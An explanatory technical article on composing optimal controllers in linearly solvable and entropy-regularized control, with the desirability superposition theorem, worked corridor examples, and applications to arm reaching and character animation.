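# Composing optimal controllers in linearly solvable and entropy-regularized control

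## Control problems in which leaving the default behaviour has a price

Optimal control studies how to choose actions over time to minimize their total cost. Engineers use it to steer robot arms, manage jet engines and route packets through networks. Reinforcement learning addresses the same kind of problem when the decision-maker has to learn the effects of its actions by trying them. In both fields, a new task usually requires a new computation. For example, if one controller moves a robot's hand to one point and a second moves it to another, combining them does not, in general, give the best controller for a task where either point will do.

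In one class of control problems, the controller is penalized for every departure from a default behaviour, and the optimal controller for certain new tasks can be calculated by simple arithmetic from controllers already computed for other tasks. Research on this and related classes focuses on when solutions to existing tasks can be combined into the optimal controller for a new one, and what the combined controller inherits from them.

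### States, costs and the Bellman equation

A control problem has a set of states, the situations the system can be in. At each step the controller picks an action, the action incurs a cost, and the system moves to a next state with probabilities that depend on the current state and action. This structure is a Markov decision process, or MDP. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The optimal cost-to-go, v(x), is the expected total cost of starting in state x and acting optimally from then on. Reinforcement learning maximizes rewards instead of minimizing costs. A reward is a cost with its sign flipped, so the value function V used in reinforcement learning is −v.

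The cost-to-go matters because it removes the need to search through whole futures, whose number grows exponentially with time. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, writes the relation that defines it, the Bellman equation, as

v(x) = min over u of { ℓ(x, u) + E[v(x′)] }

where u is an action, ℓ(x, u) its immediate cost and x′ the next state. In words, the best total from here is the cheapest sum of one step's cost and the best total from wherever that step leads.

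A robot is in a corridor with two squares, West and East. Door A opens off West and door B off East. Every move costs 1, including the move through a door, and leaving by the wrong door costs a further 10. In task 1 the correct door is A. From West the robot leaves at once, so v₁(West) = 1. From East it can leave by B for 1 + 10 = 11, or step west and leave by A for 1 + 1 = 2, so v₁(East) = 2. In task 2 the correct door is B, so by symmetry v₂(West) = 2 and v₂(East) = 1.

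When the two tasks' costs are added together, every move costs 2 and each door carries a penalty of 10, since each is wrong for one of the tasks. The lowest total cost from West is then 2 + 10 = 12, but v₁ + v₂ at West is only 3. The sum is too low because it combines the cost of leaving by A with the cost of leaving by B, and one robot cannot do both. Saxe, Earle and Rosman (2016) explain in *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* that the maximum in the Bellman equation (the minimum, when one counts costs) is nonlinear, so there is in general no simple way to get the summed task's value function from the two already known.

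If the new task instead accepts either door, the smaller of the two costs-to-go is the correct cost in this corridor, 1 from both squares. But this shortcut depends on moves having deterministic outcomes. It fails from a third square whose only exit is a chute that ends at door A or door B with equal probability. Each original task has an expected cost of 1 + 5 = 6 from there, so the shortcut gives 6, but the true cost when either door is accepted is 1.

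### Paying to change the odds

Todorov's way round the difficulty was to change what an action is. A symbol such as "go left" has meaning only through the transition probabilities behind it, and probabilities vary continuously. So in a linearly solvable MDP (LMDP) the controller chooses the next-state probabilities directly. The starting point is the passive dynamics, p(x′|x), which describe how the state moves when the controller does nothing. For a pole balanced on a cart they are the physics with the motor off; for a robot on a grid they might be a random walk. The controller replaces p with probabilities u(x′|x) of its own choosing, and the cost of a step is

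q(x) + KL(u(·|x) || p(·|x))

Here q(x) is a state cost, which can be any function that gives worse states higher values. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the distribution u differs from p. It is the average of log(u/p) over next states drawn from u, and it is zero when u and p are identical and positive otherwise.

Todorov illustrates the trade-off with a coin. Tails costs 0, heads costs 1, and the passive dynamics are a fair coin. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.50 on average. Forcing tails every time reduces the state cost to zero but adds a KL cost of log 2, about 0.69. The optimal heads probability is 0.27, which gives an expected state cost of 0.27, a KL cost of 0.11 and a total of 0.38. Optimal controllers in this framework are generally random for the same reason, since removing the remaining randomness would add more KL cost than it would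 save in state cost.

One can also read the charge as a set of prices, as Todorov does in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006). Before each transition, the controller sets a price, log(u/p), for every possible next state. It then pays the price of the state that occurs, or receives money if that price is negative. For the coin, the controller pays 0.38 for tails and receives 0.62 for heads, but heads also has a state cost of 1, so the total cost is 0.38 either way. Under the optimal control in any LMDP, price plus future cost is the same for every next state reachable from the current one.

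The controller may not give any probability to a transition that is impossible under p. This rule keeps the KL divergence defined and finite, and it prevents the controller from jumping straight to the goal. The formulation also favours error tolerance. In a shortest-path problem, a state with several equally good routes has a lower cost-to-go than a state at the same distance with only one good route, because the controller there can follow the random walk at no control cost.

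Todorov's *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009) develops the rule for combining controllers mainly in the first-exit setting. The states divide into interior states and boundary states. An episode runs through interior states until the system first reaches a boundary state x, where it pays a final cost f(x) and stops. The corridor is a problem of this kind, with the doors as its boundary. The useful quantity is the desirability function,

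z(x) = exp(−v(x))

A cost-to-go of 0 gives a desirability of 1, a cost-to-go of 1 gives 0.37, and a cost-to-go of 5 gives less than 0.01. Under the optimal control, the probability of each next state is its passive probability times its desirability, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the coin, the weights are 0.5 × 1 for tails and 0.5 × 0.37 for heads, which again gives heads a probability of 0.27. No search over actions is needed, and the Bellman equation becomes linear in the desirability z.

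This special form allows any state cost and passive dynamics, but it fixes the form of the control cost and requires that anything the controller can bring about could also happen under the passive dynamics. Many ordinary MDPs nonetheless have a close LMDP approximation. Todorov tested one on a machine-repair problem with 100 levels of wear, ten possible levels of repair spending and 50 time steps. The LMDP policy's cost was 0.9% above the true optimum, compared with 64% above for a random policy. The method had no proven error bound, so this result does not guarantee similar accuracy on other problems.

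In continuous time, the control is a force that shifts the mean of the next state but leaves the noise around it unchanged. The KL divergence then reduces to the quadratic energy cost of standard control theory, divided by the noise variance. The same force therefore incurs a smaller penalty in directions where the system is noisier.

The continuous version came first, in Kappen's *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005), which used a logarithmic change of variable to make the control equation linear for a class of noisy systems, with noise acting as temperature. Kappen credits the transform to Schrödinger and its first use in control to Wendell Fleming. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces the approach to stochastic treatments of quantum mechanics from the 1960s onward. Todorov arrived at the discrete version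 independently in 2006 and published the composition rule in 2009. Dvijotham and Todorov write in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (2012) that the older results they and Kappen built on had existed for over 30 years without anyone using them to solve a control problem.

### The reinforcement-learning version

A reinforcement learner picks actions, so the charge falls on its policy. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning begins with a reference policy, π̄(a|s), which gives default probabilities for each action a in state s. A learner with policy π then receives, on average,

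r(s, a) − τ KL(π(·|s) || π̄(·|s))

at each step, where r is the ordinary reward and τ, the temperature, sets how heavily departures count. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Soft $Q(\lambda)$*, trace this objective back to the work of Kappen and Todorov. When the reference policy is uniform, the scheme is equivalent to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the learner for keeping its choices varied.

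The soft Q-function, Q(s, a), is the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards, with all later KL charges included. It leaves out the charge for the current step, because the action is already fixed. The best policy given Q is the Boltzmann policy, in which the probability of an action is proportional to π̄(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ). *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) presents it as the counterpart of the greedy policy in ordinary reinforcement learning, which always takes the action with the highest Q. The value of the state is a soft maximum:

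V(s) = τ log Σₐ π̄(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

Suppose two actions have soft Q-values of 1 and 0 and the reference policy is uniform. At τ = 1, the better action has probability 0.73 and the state has value 0.62. At τ = 0.1, the better action is almost certain and the value rises to 0.93, close to the ordinary maximum of 1. At τ = 10, the policy stays close to the reference, with probability 0.52 on the better action, and the value is 0.51, close to the average of 0.5.

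Penalizing deviation from the reference policy can produce behaviour that looks wasteful. *Will it Blend?* (Van Niekerk, James and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one state and a goal. Going right reaches the goal, going left leaves the agent where it is, and each move costs 1. With a uniform reference policy, the optimal policy sometimes goes left at every temperature above zero. At τ = 1 it does so on about 18% of moves, because always going right would add more in KL penalty than it would save in step costs.

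### When actions have noisy outcomes

An LMDP controller sets the probabilities of next states, whereas a reinforcement learner sets the probabilities of actions and the environment determines what each action leads to. If every action has only one outcome, choosing an action is the same as choosing a next state. *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) therefore describes an LMDP control as a stochastic policy over deterministic actions.

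*Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory* (Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an unconstrained problem, in which the agent can also alter the transition dynamics for a penalty, from a constrained one, in which it controls only its policy. The two problems differ when outcomes are noisy. In many practical settings only the constrained problem makes sense, because the agent cannot change the probabilities of random outcomes such as die rolls.

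The unconstrained formula overvalues risky actions when the agent cannot alter the dynamics. For example, an action might lead with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth −10, at a temperature of 1. Its ordinary expected value is 0, but the unconstrained formula averages the exponentials and takes the logarithm, which gives 9.3. That figure is correct for a controller that can make the good outcome nearly certain for a control penalty of about 0.7. A learner that has to accept the even odds but uses this formula would choose the gamble over a safe action worth 5. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes such Q-functions as optimistic and the resulting behaviour as risk-seeking. Holding the dynamics fixed during the optimization corrects this by restoring the ordinary average over next states. But the equation then mixes ordinary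 averages with averages of exponentials, and it is no longer linear in z when outcomes are noisy. Results proved for LMDPs therefore carry over most directly to reinforcement learning with deterministic transitions, which van Niekerk and colleagues assume.

### Either goal, or both at once

Two tasks can be combined in more than one way. In OR composition, achieving any one of the goals counts as success. In AND composition, all the tasks' rewards matter at once, usually because the new reward is their sum or average.

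A building has three exits, A, B and C, and leaving by an unacceptable exit has a final cost of 10. In task 1, exits A and C are acceptable, and in task 2, B and C are. In the OR task, all three are acceptable. The AND task adds the two final costs, which gives 10 at A, 10 at B and 0 at C.

The component solutions contain much less information about the AND task. Suppose that moves are deterministic and each step costs 1 in every task. Suppose also that one state is a single step from both A and B but 20 steps from C, and another state is a single step from C. Both component tasks have a cost-to-go of 1 at both states, as does the OR task. The AND task has a cost-to-go of 11 at the state near A and B, where the optimal plan is to accept the penalty, and 1 at the state near C. Because the component values are the same at both states but the AND values differ, no formula that uses only the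 component values at the current state can be correct for AND.

The exact result for LMDPs applies to OR. When the exponentials of the final costs combine as a weighted sum, so do the desirability functions. For AND, van Niekerk and colleagues cite an approximation by Tuomas Haarnoja and others that averages the component Q-functions. Its error depends on how much the component policies differ.

An exact combination also does not guarantee that the composite controller inherits the properties of its components. Optimality means the lowest expected total cost under the new task's cost function. If engineers have checked that each component controller stays out of a loading bay, for example, the composite's optimality alone does not show that it will stay out too.

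## Why desirability functions add, shown on a task with two exits

The rule for combining LMDP controllers follows from the linearity of the Bellman equation in the desirability z.

### From a minimum to a linear equation

In an LMDP the Bellman equation takes the form

v(x) = q(x) + min over u of { KL(u(·|x) || p(·|x)) + Σ u(x′|x) v(x′) }

where the sum runs over next states x′. Todorov carries out the minimization by hand. Both terms in the braces are averages over next states drawn from u, so they merge into one average of log(u/p) + v(x′). Since v(x′) = −log z(x′), this is the average of

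log [ u(x′|x) / (p(x′|x) z(x′)) ]

The expression resembles a KL divergence between u and the product pz. But the values of pz do not sum to 1 over next states, as probabilities must. They sum to

G[z](x) = Σ p(x′|x) z(x′)

which is the average desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics. Dividing pz by G[z](x) makes it a proper distribution, and compensating for the division leaves

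−log G[z](x) + KL( u(·|x) || p(·|x) z(·) / G[z](x) )

The controller can influence only the KL term, which is smallest when its two distributions are identical. The optimal control is therefore the rule from the coin example:

u*(x′|x) = p(x′|x) z(x′) / G[z](x)

With this choice the KL term vanishes and v(x) = q(x) − log G[z](x). Taking exponentials gives the linear Bellman equation:

exp(q(x)) z(x) = G[z](x)

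On the boundary, z(x) = exp(−f(x)). A problem with n interior states therefore becomes n linear equations in n unknowns, which need solving only once. Policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, solves a linear system of the same size in every round.

### The corridor

Five cells, numbered 0 to 4, lie in a row. Cells 0 and 4 are exits. From any other cell the passive walk moves left or right with probability 1/2, and each step has a running cost of 0.22, chosen so that exp(−q) = 0.8. In every interior cell the linear Bellman equation then reads

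z(x) = 0.8 × ½ (z(x−1) + z(x+1)) = 0.4 (z(x−1) + z(x+1))

Task A accepts only exit 0. Leaving there is free and leaving by exit 4 has an infinite final cost, so z_A(0) = 1 and z_A(4) = 0. The three equations are

z_A(1) = 0.4 (1 + z_A(2))
z_A(2) = 0.4 (z_A(1) + z_A(3))
z_A(3) = 0.4 z_A(2)

Substituting the equations for cells 1 and 3 into the one for cell 2 gives z_A(2) = 0.16 + 0.32 z_A(2), so z_A(2) = 0.16/0.68 = 60/255. Then z_A(1) = 126/255 and z_A(3) = 24/255. Task B accepts only exit 4, so by symmetry its values for cells 1, 2 and 3 are 24/255, 60/255 and 126/255.

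Now let both exits be free. By symmetry z(1) = z(3), so z(2) = 0.8 z(1) and z(1) = 0.4 (1 + z(2)). The solution is z(1) = z(3) = 150/255 and z(2) = 120/255. In every cell, z equals z_A + z_B.

| Cell | z_A | z_B | z for both exits | Chance of stepping left: A | B | Both exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126/255 | 24/255 | 150/255 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 60/255 | 60/255 | 120/255 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
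| 3 | 24/255 | 126/255 | 150/255 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.32 |

The middle cell has a cost-to-go of 1.45 in each component task but only 0.75 in the two-exit task, where the controller can leave the random walk unchanged at that cell.

### The theorem and its proof

Todorov's theorem covers any number K of component tasks with the same passive dynamics, running cost, interior and boundary. Task k has final cost f_k, desirability function z_k and optimal controller u_k. Suppose that the composite task's final cost is

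f(x) = −log Σ w_k exp(−f_k(x))

for some weights w_k. Then z(x) = Σ w_k z_k(x) in every state, interior states included.

On the boundary this is only the assumption rewritten, since z = exp(−f) there. In the interior, each component satisfies exp(q) z_k = G[z_k]. Multiply each of these equations by its weight and add them up. Because q and G are the same for every task, the result is

exp(q) Σ w_k z_k = G[Σ w_k z_k]

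So the weighted sum satisfies the composite task's own equation and has the right boundary values.

No other function solves the corridor's equations. If there were two solutions, their difference would be zero at the exits, and in each interior cell it would equal 0.8 times the average of its values in the two neighbouring cells. Its largest absolute value could then be at most 0.8 times itself, so the difference is zero everywhere. Todorov's general version of the argument assumes that running costs are never negative. If each step in this corridor earned a reward of about 0.35 or more, the controller could gain without limit by staying in the corridor, and the equations would have no valid solution.

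The rule for controllers follows by substitution. Replacing z with Σ w_k z_k in the formula for u* gives

u*(x′|x) = Σ m_k(x) u_k(x′|x), with m_k(x) = w_k G[z_k](x) / Σ w_s G[z_s](x)

Since G[z_k] = exp(q) z_k, the factor exp(q) cancels, which leaves the mixture weight

m_k(x) = w_k z_k(x) / Σ w_s z_s(x)

With equal weights in the corridor, m_A(1) = 126/150 = 0.84. Controller A steps from cell 1 to exit 0 with probability 17/21, and controller B never does, because exit 0 is forbidden in its task. The composite therefore takes that step with probability 0.84 × 17/21 = 0.68. The direct formula also gives 1/(1 + 120/255) = 0.68. The mixture weight m_A falls to 0.50 in cell 2 and 0.16 in cell 3. In each cell, m_A is also the probability that the composite, starting there, eventually leaves by exit 0, because whole trajectories mix in the same proportions.

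The fixed weights w_k set the final cost at each exit. Setting w_A = 1 and w_B = 0.1 gives exit 0 a final cost of 0 and exit 4 a final cost of −log 0.1 ≈ 2.3. In cell 3, next to exit 4, the composite controller now turns back with probability 0.72 instead of 0.32. Multiplying all the weights by the same number adds a constant to the final cost and leaves the controller unchanged.

Computing the mixture weights requires the desirability functions as well as the controllers. In cell 1, knowing that A usually goes left and B always goes right is not enough to determine how much weight each should get. *Distributed Algorithms for Linearly-Solvable Optimal Control in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) points out that the rule does not strictly apply to controllers from policy-search methods, because these methods usually leave the desirability function unknown.

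In their overview chapter, Dvijotham and Todorov write the rule as u* = Σ w_k u_k, with no state-dependent weights. Their u is the factor by which the controller multiplies the passive probabilities before rescaling them. The optimal factor is the desirability, so the two versions agree.

### Continuous time

In the continuous-time problem the state follows

dx = a(x) dt + B(x)(u dt + σ dω)

where a(x) is the passive drift, u the control force, B(x) the way that force enters the system, ω Brownian motion and σ the noise amplitude. The cost per unit time is q(x) + ‖u‖²/(2σ²).

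The best force is −σ²Bᵀv_x, where v_x is the gradient of the cost-to-go. Putting it back into the continuous-time Bellman equation leaves a term that is quadratic in v_x. The substitution v = −log z removes this term, because the second derivative of a logarithm contains a quadratic term of its own, and here the two have equal size and opposite sign. The remaining equation is linear:

q(x) z(x) = L[z](x)

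where L[z] is the expected rate of change of z under the passive dynamics.

The cancellation depends on matching the noise to the control cost. For a noise matrix C and a control cost ½uᵀRu, Todorov shows the terms cancel when CCᵀ = BR⁻¹Bᵀ. Noise must therefore enter through the same channels as the control, and must be stronger where the control cost is lower. A vehicle whose motor pushes it only forwards while gusts push it sideways does not meet the condition.

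In terms of z the optimal force is u* = σ²Bᵀz_x/z, which pushes towards higher desirability. If z = Σ w_k z_k, the same algebra as before gives

u*(x) = Σ m_k(x) u_k(x)

with the same m_k. Here the controller averages the forces themselves, whereas in discrete time it averages probabilities. The two rules agree in the limit of short time steps. Over a time h, a force moves the mean of the next state by an amount proportional to h, but noise spreads it by an amount proportional to √h. For small h, a random choice between two forces is therefore almost indistinguishable from applying their average.

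Averaging controllers does not always produce a compromise between their targets. Suppose that a point moves on a line with a = 0, B = 1, σ = 1 and no running cost, and that it must finish very close to either −1 or +1. With time s remaining, the controller for target c applies the force (c − x)/s. At x = 0.2 and s = 1, the forces for +1 and −1 are 0.8 and −1.2, with mixture weights 0.60 and 0.40. They almost cancel, so the composite applies very little force while noise might still move the point towards one target without control effort. At the same position with s = 0.1, the weight on +1 is 0.98 and the composite pushes towards it with a force of 7.6.

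*Compositionality of Linearly Solvable Optimal Control in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) proves the same rule for teams of agents that control their joint state, with weights scaled to sum to 1.

### Why the composite is an OR

The formula −log Σ w_k exp(−f_k) is a soft minimum. With weights of 1, it is at most log K below the smallest component cost and never above it. Final costs of 0 and 10 combine to almost exactly 0, and final costs of 10 and 10 combine to 9.3. A boundary state therefore has a low final cost in the composite if it has a low final cost in at least one component.

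Adding the final costs would give 10 and 20. It would also multiply the desirabilities on the boundary, since exp(−(f_A + f_B)) = exp(−f_A) exp(−f_B). But multiplying the boundary values of two solutions to a linear equation does not generally multiply the solutions in the interior. For example, let the wrong exit in each corridor task cost 10 instead of infinity. In the summed task both exits cost 10, and the cost-to-go from cell 2 is 10.75 if the running cost is counted once. The product z_A z_B would imply a cost of 2.89.

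The soft minimum differs from a plain OR where tasks overlap. Suppose one task can end at a front door or a side door, and another can end at a back door or the same side door. With weights of 1, the side door has a desirability of 2 in the composite and the other two doors have 1. This makes the side door's cost 0.69 lower, although someone who wanted any of the three doors would be indifferent between them. The difference matters little when the other costs are large compared with 0.69.

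### What fails without each condition

According to Saxe and colleagues, the tasks must have the same states, transition dynamics and internal rewards, and may differ only in their boundary rewards. The corridor example shows why each condition is needed.

The two tasks must have the same passive dynamics because the proof adds equations that contain the same G. Suppose task B were solved for a walk that steps right with probability 3/4. The sum z_A + z_B in cell 2 would then be 0.71. The correct two-exit value is 0.47 under the fair walk and 0.53 under the drifting walk, so the sum solves neither problem.

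The running cost must match for the same reason. If each step of task B had multiplied desirability by 0.5 instead of 0.8, the sum in cell 2 would be 0.31, but the correct value is 0.47 when every step multiplies by 0.8 and 0.14 when every step multiplies by 0.5. An engineer therefore cannot exactly combine a controller trained with a penalty for crossing a wet floor with one trained without it.

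Changing which cells are exits changes where the linear equation holds. If task A had been solved in a corridor where cell 4 was a dead end, from which the passive walk always returned to cell 3, z_A(4) would be 0.12 instead of 0, and the sum at exit 4 would be 1.12 instead of 1. The composite would then favor exit 4 too strongly. The opposite mismatch is worse, because if a component task ends in a cell that the composite can pass through, the component's desirability need not satisfy the linear equation in that cell.

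Identical boundaries are sufficient but not necessary. *Generalization of Safe Optimal Control Actions on Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) extends the rule to component and composite tasks with different terminal states, provided that the weighted sum of desirabilities is correct on the composite's boundary. In the dead-end example, lowering task B's weight to 0.88 would repair the sum by bringing the value at exit 4 back to 1.

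The components must also be able to represent the new final cost. Two components are enough for the corridor, because w_A and w_B can set the final costs at the two exits independently. A boundary with thousands of states needs far more components to represent every possible final cost.

The LMDP framework also requires that future costs count in full and that the task have a final cost. Under discounting, where a cost one step later counts for only a fraction α of its size, the equation becomes z = exp(−q) G[z^α]. Its solutions don't add, because a power of a sum is not the sum of the powers. With α = 0.9 in the corridor, the component values in cell 2 add to 0.58, but the two-exit value is 0.52. Tasks that run forever and minimize average cost keep a linear equation but have no final cost to vary. Dvijotham and Todorov note that combined controllers may still be good approximations for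 these tasks without being optimal.

The other requirement is control over the transition probabilities. In *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025) study problems with separate KL penalties on the policy and on changes to the transitions. They prove a composition theorem when the two penalties have equal weight. With unequal weights, a power of z appears in the equation, much as it does under discounting.

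Their theorem alters the transitions only in the calculation, not in the real system. Composition therefore remains exact when actions have noisy outcomes, but only for controllers with the risk-seeking optimism described earlier.

### Negative weights

The superposition proof doesn't require the weights to be positive. Todorov also allows components whose values are zero or negative, as long as the weighted sum is positive on the whole boundary. The sum is then positive in the interior too, because each interior value is a combination of boundary values with non-negative coefficients.

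A negative weight subtracts a component. In the example with three doors, suppose a third component accepts only the side door. Weights of 1, 1 and −1 then give all three doors a desirability of exactly 1, which removes the double counting and produces a plain OR.

If a mixture weight is negative, the mixture still gives the correct controller, but we can no longer run it by choosing a component at random in each step, because the weights are not probabilities. Suppose we have solved the corridor's two-exit task and task A, but not task B. Then z_B = z − z_A, which in cell 1 correctly gives 150/255 − 126/255 = 24/255. The mixture weights there are 150/24 = 6.25 for the two-exit controller and −126/24 = −5.25 for controller A. The probability of stepping left is 6.25 × 0.68 − 5.25 × 17/21 = 0, which is also correct.

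Subtraction also magnifies relative errors. If the stored value of z in cell 1 is 1% too high, the calculated z_B there is about 6% too high. A weighted sum that is negative at some boundary state corresponds to no task, because exp(−f) is positive for every finite cost f. Todorov had a similar problem with numerically built components. Their combinations were negative in places near the boundary, so the cost-to-go was undefined there.

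### Rényi costs and attitudes to risk

The KL divergence is not the only price that leads to a linear equation. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, consider controllers that care about the spread of their total cost as well as its mean. Such a controller minimizes

(1/α) log E[exp(α × total cost)]

which for small α is approximately the mean plus α/2 times the variance. A positive α makes the controller risk-averse and a negative α makes it risk-seeking.

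Applying this objective directly to an LMDP would keep the KL cost inside the exponential. Dvijotham and Todorov replace it with a Rényi divergence, a member of a family of measures that includes the KL divergence:

D_α(p || u) = 1/(α(α − 1)) × log Σ p(x′|x)^α u(x′|x)^(1−α)

As α approaches 0, the Rényi cost becomes KL(u || p) and the problem reduces to an ordinary LMDP. The Rényi cost replaces the KL cost partly for convenience, because it preserves linearity. But the two costs coincide for Gaussian distributions with equal covariance, so in continuous time the method solves the standard risk-sensitive problem.

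For α other than 1, the quantity that obeys a linear equation is z = exp(−(1 − α)v), and the equation is z = exp(−(1 − α)q) G[z]. Weighted sums of these functions solve the task with final cost

f = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ w_k exp((α − 1) f_k)

At α = 0 the formula is again the soft minimum. Above α = 1 the exponent changes sign and the formula becomes a soft maximum, which is a form of AND because a boundary state has a low cost only if its cost is low in every component. The existence proof for first-exit problems covers α only up to 1, but a solution can exist beyond that. In the five-cell corridor, one exists up to an α of about 2.55.

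When α is exactly 1, the cost-to-go satisfies a linear equation, v = q + G[v], so both final and running costs can be added across tasks. If the wrong exit costs 10, the costs-to-go from cell 1 are 3.17 for task A and 8.17 for task B. A task with both sets of costs has a cost-to-go of 11.34, the sum of the two.

The values add exactly in this AND because control no longer gains anything in the worst case, which is a serious drawback. Dvijotham and Todorov show that a risk-averse controller behaves like a player facing an adversary who can also change the transition probabilities, subject to a penalty. At α = 1 the adversary exactly cancels the controller's effect, so the cost-to-go equals the expected cost under the passive dynamics.

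When α is not 0, the rule for mixing controllers changes. The optimal control is still proportional to p exp(−v), but exp(−v) no longer adds. At α = 1, the composite controller multiplies powers of the component controllers' probabilities instead of averaging the probabilities. In continuous time, the composite force is still a weighted average of the component forces when α is not 1, with weights computed from the new z.

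Dvijotham and Todorov tested the effect of α on a point mass moving over two hills. The cost fell with height, and noise could push the mass off a peak. One hill was taller but steeper than the other. With α = −0.1 the controller favoured the taller hill, with α = 0.1 it kept the mass on the broader one, and with α = 0 the mass spent almost equal time on each.

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, object that this framework assumes a controller can set the transition distribution freely. They regularize the policy instead, and show that when the dynamics are deterministic, the problem is linearly solvable without that assumption. The optimal policy is then the same for every risk setting they allow, and equals the maximum-entropy policy.

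Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026) prove in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* that continuous-time risk-sensitive control amounts to minimizing a Rényi divergence between the controlled path distribution and a target that favours trajectories with low penalties. The equivalence ties the penalty on control to the order of the divergence, and so to the risk sensitivity. If two components have the same noise and target but different risk sensitivities, they penalize the same force differently. Their desirability functions then satisfy different equations, so adding them does not generally solve a composite task.

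## Arm movements, animated characters and small sets of primitives

The composition rule needs component tasks with known solutions. A convenient source of these is the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. Its optimal controller is a linear function of the state, so doubling the distance from the target doubles the corrective force.

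### Mixtures of regulators

Todorov gives each component a final cost of ½xᵀF_k x, which makes its cost-to-go at time t

v_k(x, t) = ½xᵀV_k(t)x + α_k(t)

Integrating two ordinary differential equations backwards from the final time gives V_k and α_k. The composite task has the final cost −log Σ w_k exp(−½xᵀF_k x), which is generally not quadratic. The sum inside the logarithm is a mixture of Gaussians, and with enough of them the composite cost can approximate any final cost arbitrarily closely. Combining linear controllers therefore gives exact nonlinear controllers for tasks outside the linear-quadratic class.

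In the example, a point moves along a line for 10 time units according to dx = u dt + 0.2 dω, with no running cost. Component k has a target c_k, a weight of 1 and a final cost of ½d_k(x − c_k)², where d_k sets the steepness.

With a single target at 0 and d = 5, the task is an ordinary regulator. The force per unit of distance rises from 0.07 at the start to 0.2 at the end.

A second task combines targets at −1, 0 and 1, with d = 5, 0.1 and 15. The middle component is almost flat, so the final cost has two valleys of about equal depth, near −1 and 1, and the right-hand one is narrower. The control law is no longer linear. It also depends on the terms α_k, which engineers rarely compute for a single regulator because they do not affect its control. Here α_k is the expected cost of starting on target k and finishing near it despite the noise. With 10 time units left, it is 0.55 for the target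 at −1 and 0.97 for the steeper one at 1. At position 0, leaving out these terms would raise the right-hand target's mixture weight from 0.10 to 0.19.

The last task has seven targets, evenly spaced from −1.5 to 1.5, each with d = 5. Their bumps overlap so much that the final cost is flat across the middle. The controller pushes the point into this flat region from outside. Once the point is inside, the targets' pulls cancel and the controller does nothing, which saves energy.

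### Reaching for one of two targets

Todorov also modelled human reaching with a two-link arm that moves in a horizontal plane. The state includes the angles and angular velocities of the shoulder and elbow. A constant running cost penalizes movements that take longer, and the final cost grows with the squared distance between hand and target. A fifth state variable tracks how long the hand has been moving slowly, and the movement ends when that time is long enough. The model needs this variable because the hand is still not only at the end of the movement but also at the start and wherever it reverses direction.

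A grid with 51 values for each of the first four variables and 3 for the fifth has about 20 million states. The matrix of passive transition probabilities has a row and a column for each state, but only about 50 entries in each row are nonzero, because noise cannot move the arm far in one 0.02-second step. Repeatedly substituting the current estimate into the linear Bellman equation gave a solution after about 30 iterations, in less than two minutes.

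The resulting controller produced reaches of different lengths, and longer reaches took more time. Their speeds were similar at first and diverged later, as they do in people. The results were preliminary, and the grid would not have extended to a more realistic arm, because adding two muscle variables at the same resolution would multiply the number of states by 2,601.

A mixture of the controllers for two targets took the hand to one target or the other, depending on where the hand started. It could also switch targets if the hand was pushed mid-movement. Todorov attributes this to the targets being far apart and the final costs being steep. With closer targets or gentler costs, the mixture would interpolate, steering the hand toward a point between the targets.

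The point on a line shows where the change occurs. For targets at −c and c with the same steepness d, the composition rule gives the force

u = σ²(c tanh(cx/S) − x)/S, with S = 1/d + σ²s

where s is the time remaining. The −x term pulls the point back to the middle, and the tanh term pushes it towards the nearer target. Close to the middle, the push is stronger than the pull only if c² is greater than S. With σ = 0.2 and d = 5, S is never less than 0.2. Targets at ±0.4 have c² = 0.16, so the controller steers for 0 throughout. Targets at ±1 have c² = 1, so the controller starts to favour the nearer target once fewer than 20 time units remain.

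Before then, it steers toward the middle, because noise may still carry the point part of the way to a target, as in the earlier two-target example. Kappen derived the limiting case, in which the point must hit a target exactly, in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2005). In a simulation with σ = 1, the optimal controller kept the point near the middle until about one time unit remained. A controller that ignored the noise committed to a target immediately and used more force early on.

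### Combining dives, jumps and steps

An animated character can have tens of state variables, far too many to discretize on a grid. In *Linear Bellman Combination for Control of Character Animation* (2009), da Silva, Durand and Popović independently derived the same composition rule for tasks of fixed duration and applied it to such characters.

Their method starts from an example movement that an existing controller produces. An optimizer improves this movement, and a linear-quadratic regulator then corrects small departures from it. The same calculation gives a quadratic approximation to the cost-to-go near the movement. The mixture weights come from this approximation. The composite controller is therefore a mixture of regulators, each built around a different movement.

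The method can interpolate between controllers or coordinate several of them. Interpolation uses the fixed weights w_k that make the composite's final cost match a desired one as closely as possible. For example, combining a dive that rotated too little with one that rotated too far produced a dive that entered the water vertically. Other examples combined a short step with a long one, and take-offs for jumps of different heights. Coordination sets every w_k to 1, so the mixture weights at each moment depend only on the estimated costs-to-go.

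Da Silva and colleagues compared the method with naive blending, which averages the controllers' outputs in fixed proportions. The naive blend of the two dives did not end vertically, and a naive blend of jumps failed to land. In another test, a two-link gymnast on a high bar had to swing up to a handstand, starting between two positions that existing controllers could handle. The composite controller finished closer to the handstand than either controller alone or a simple blend of the two.

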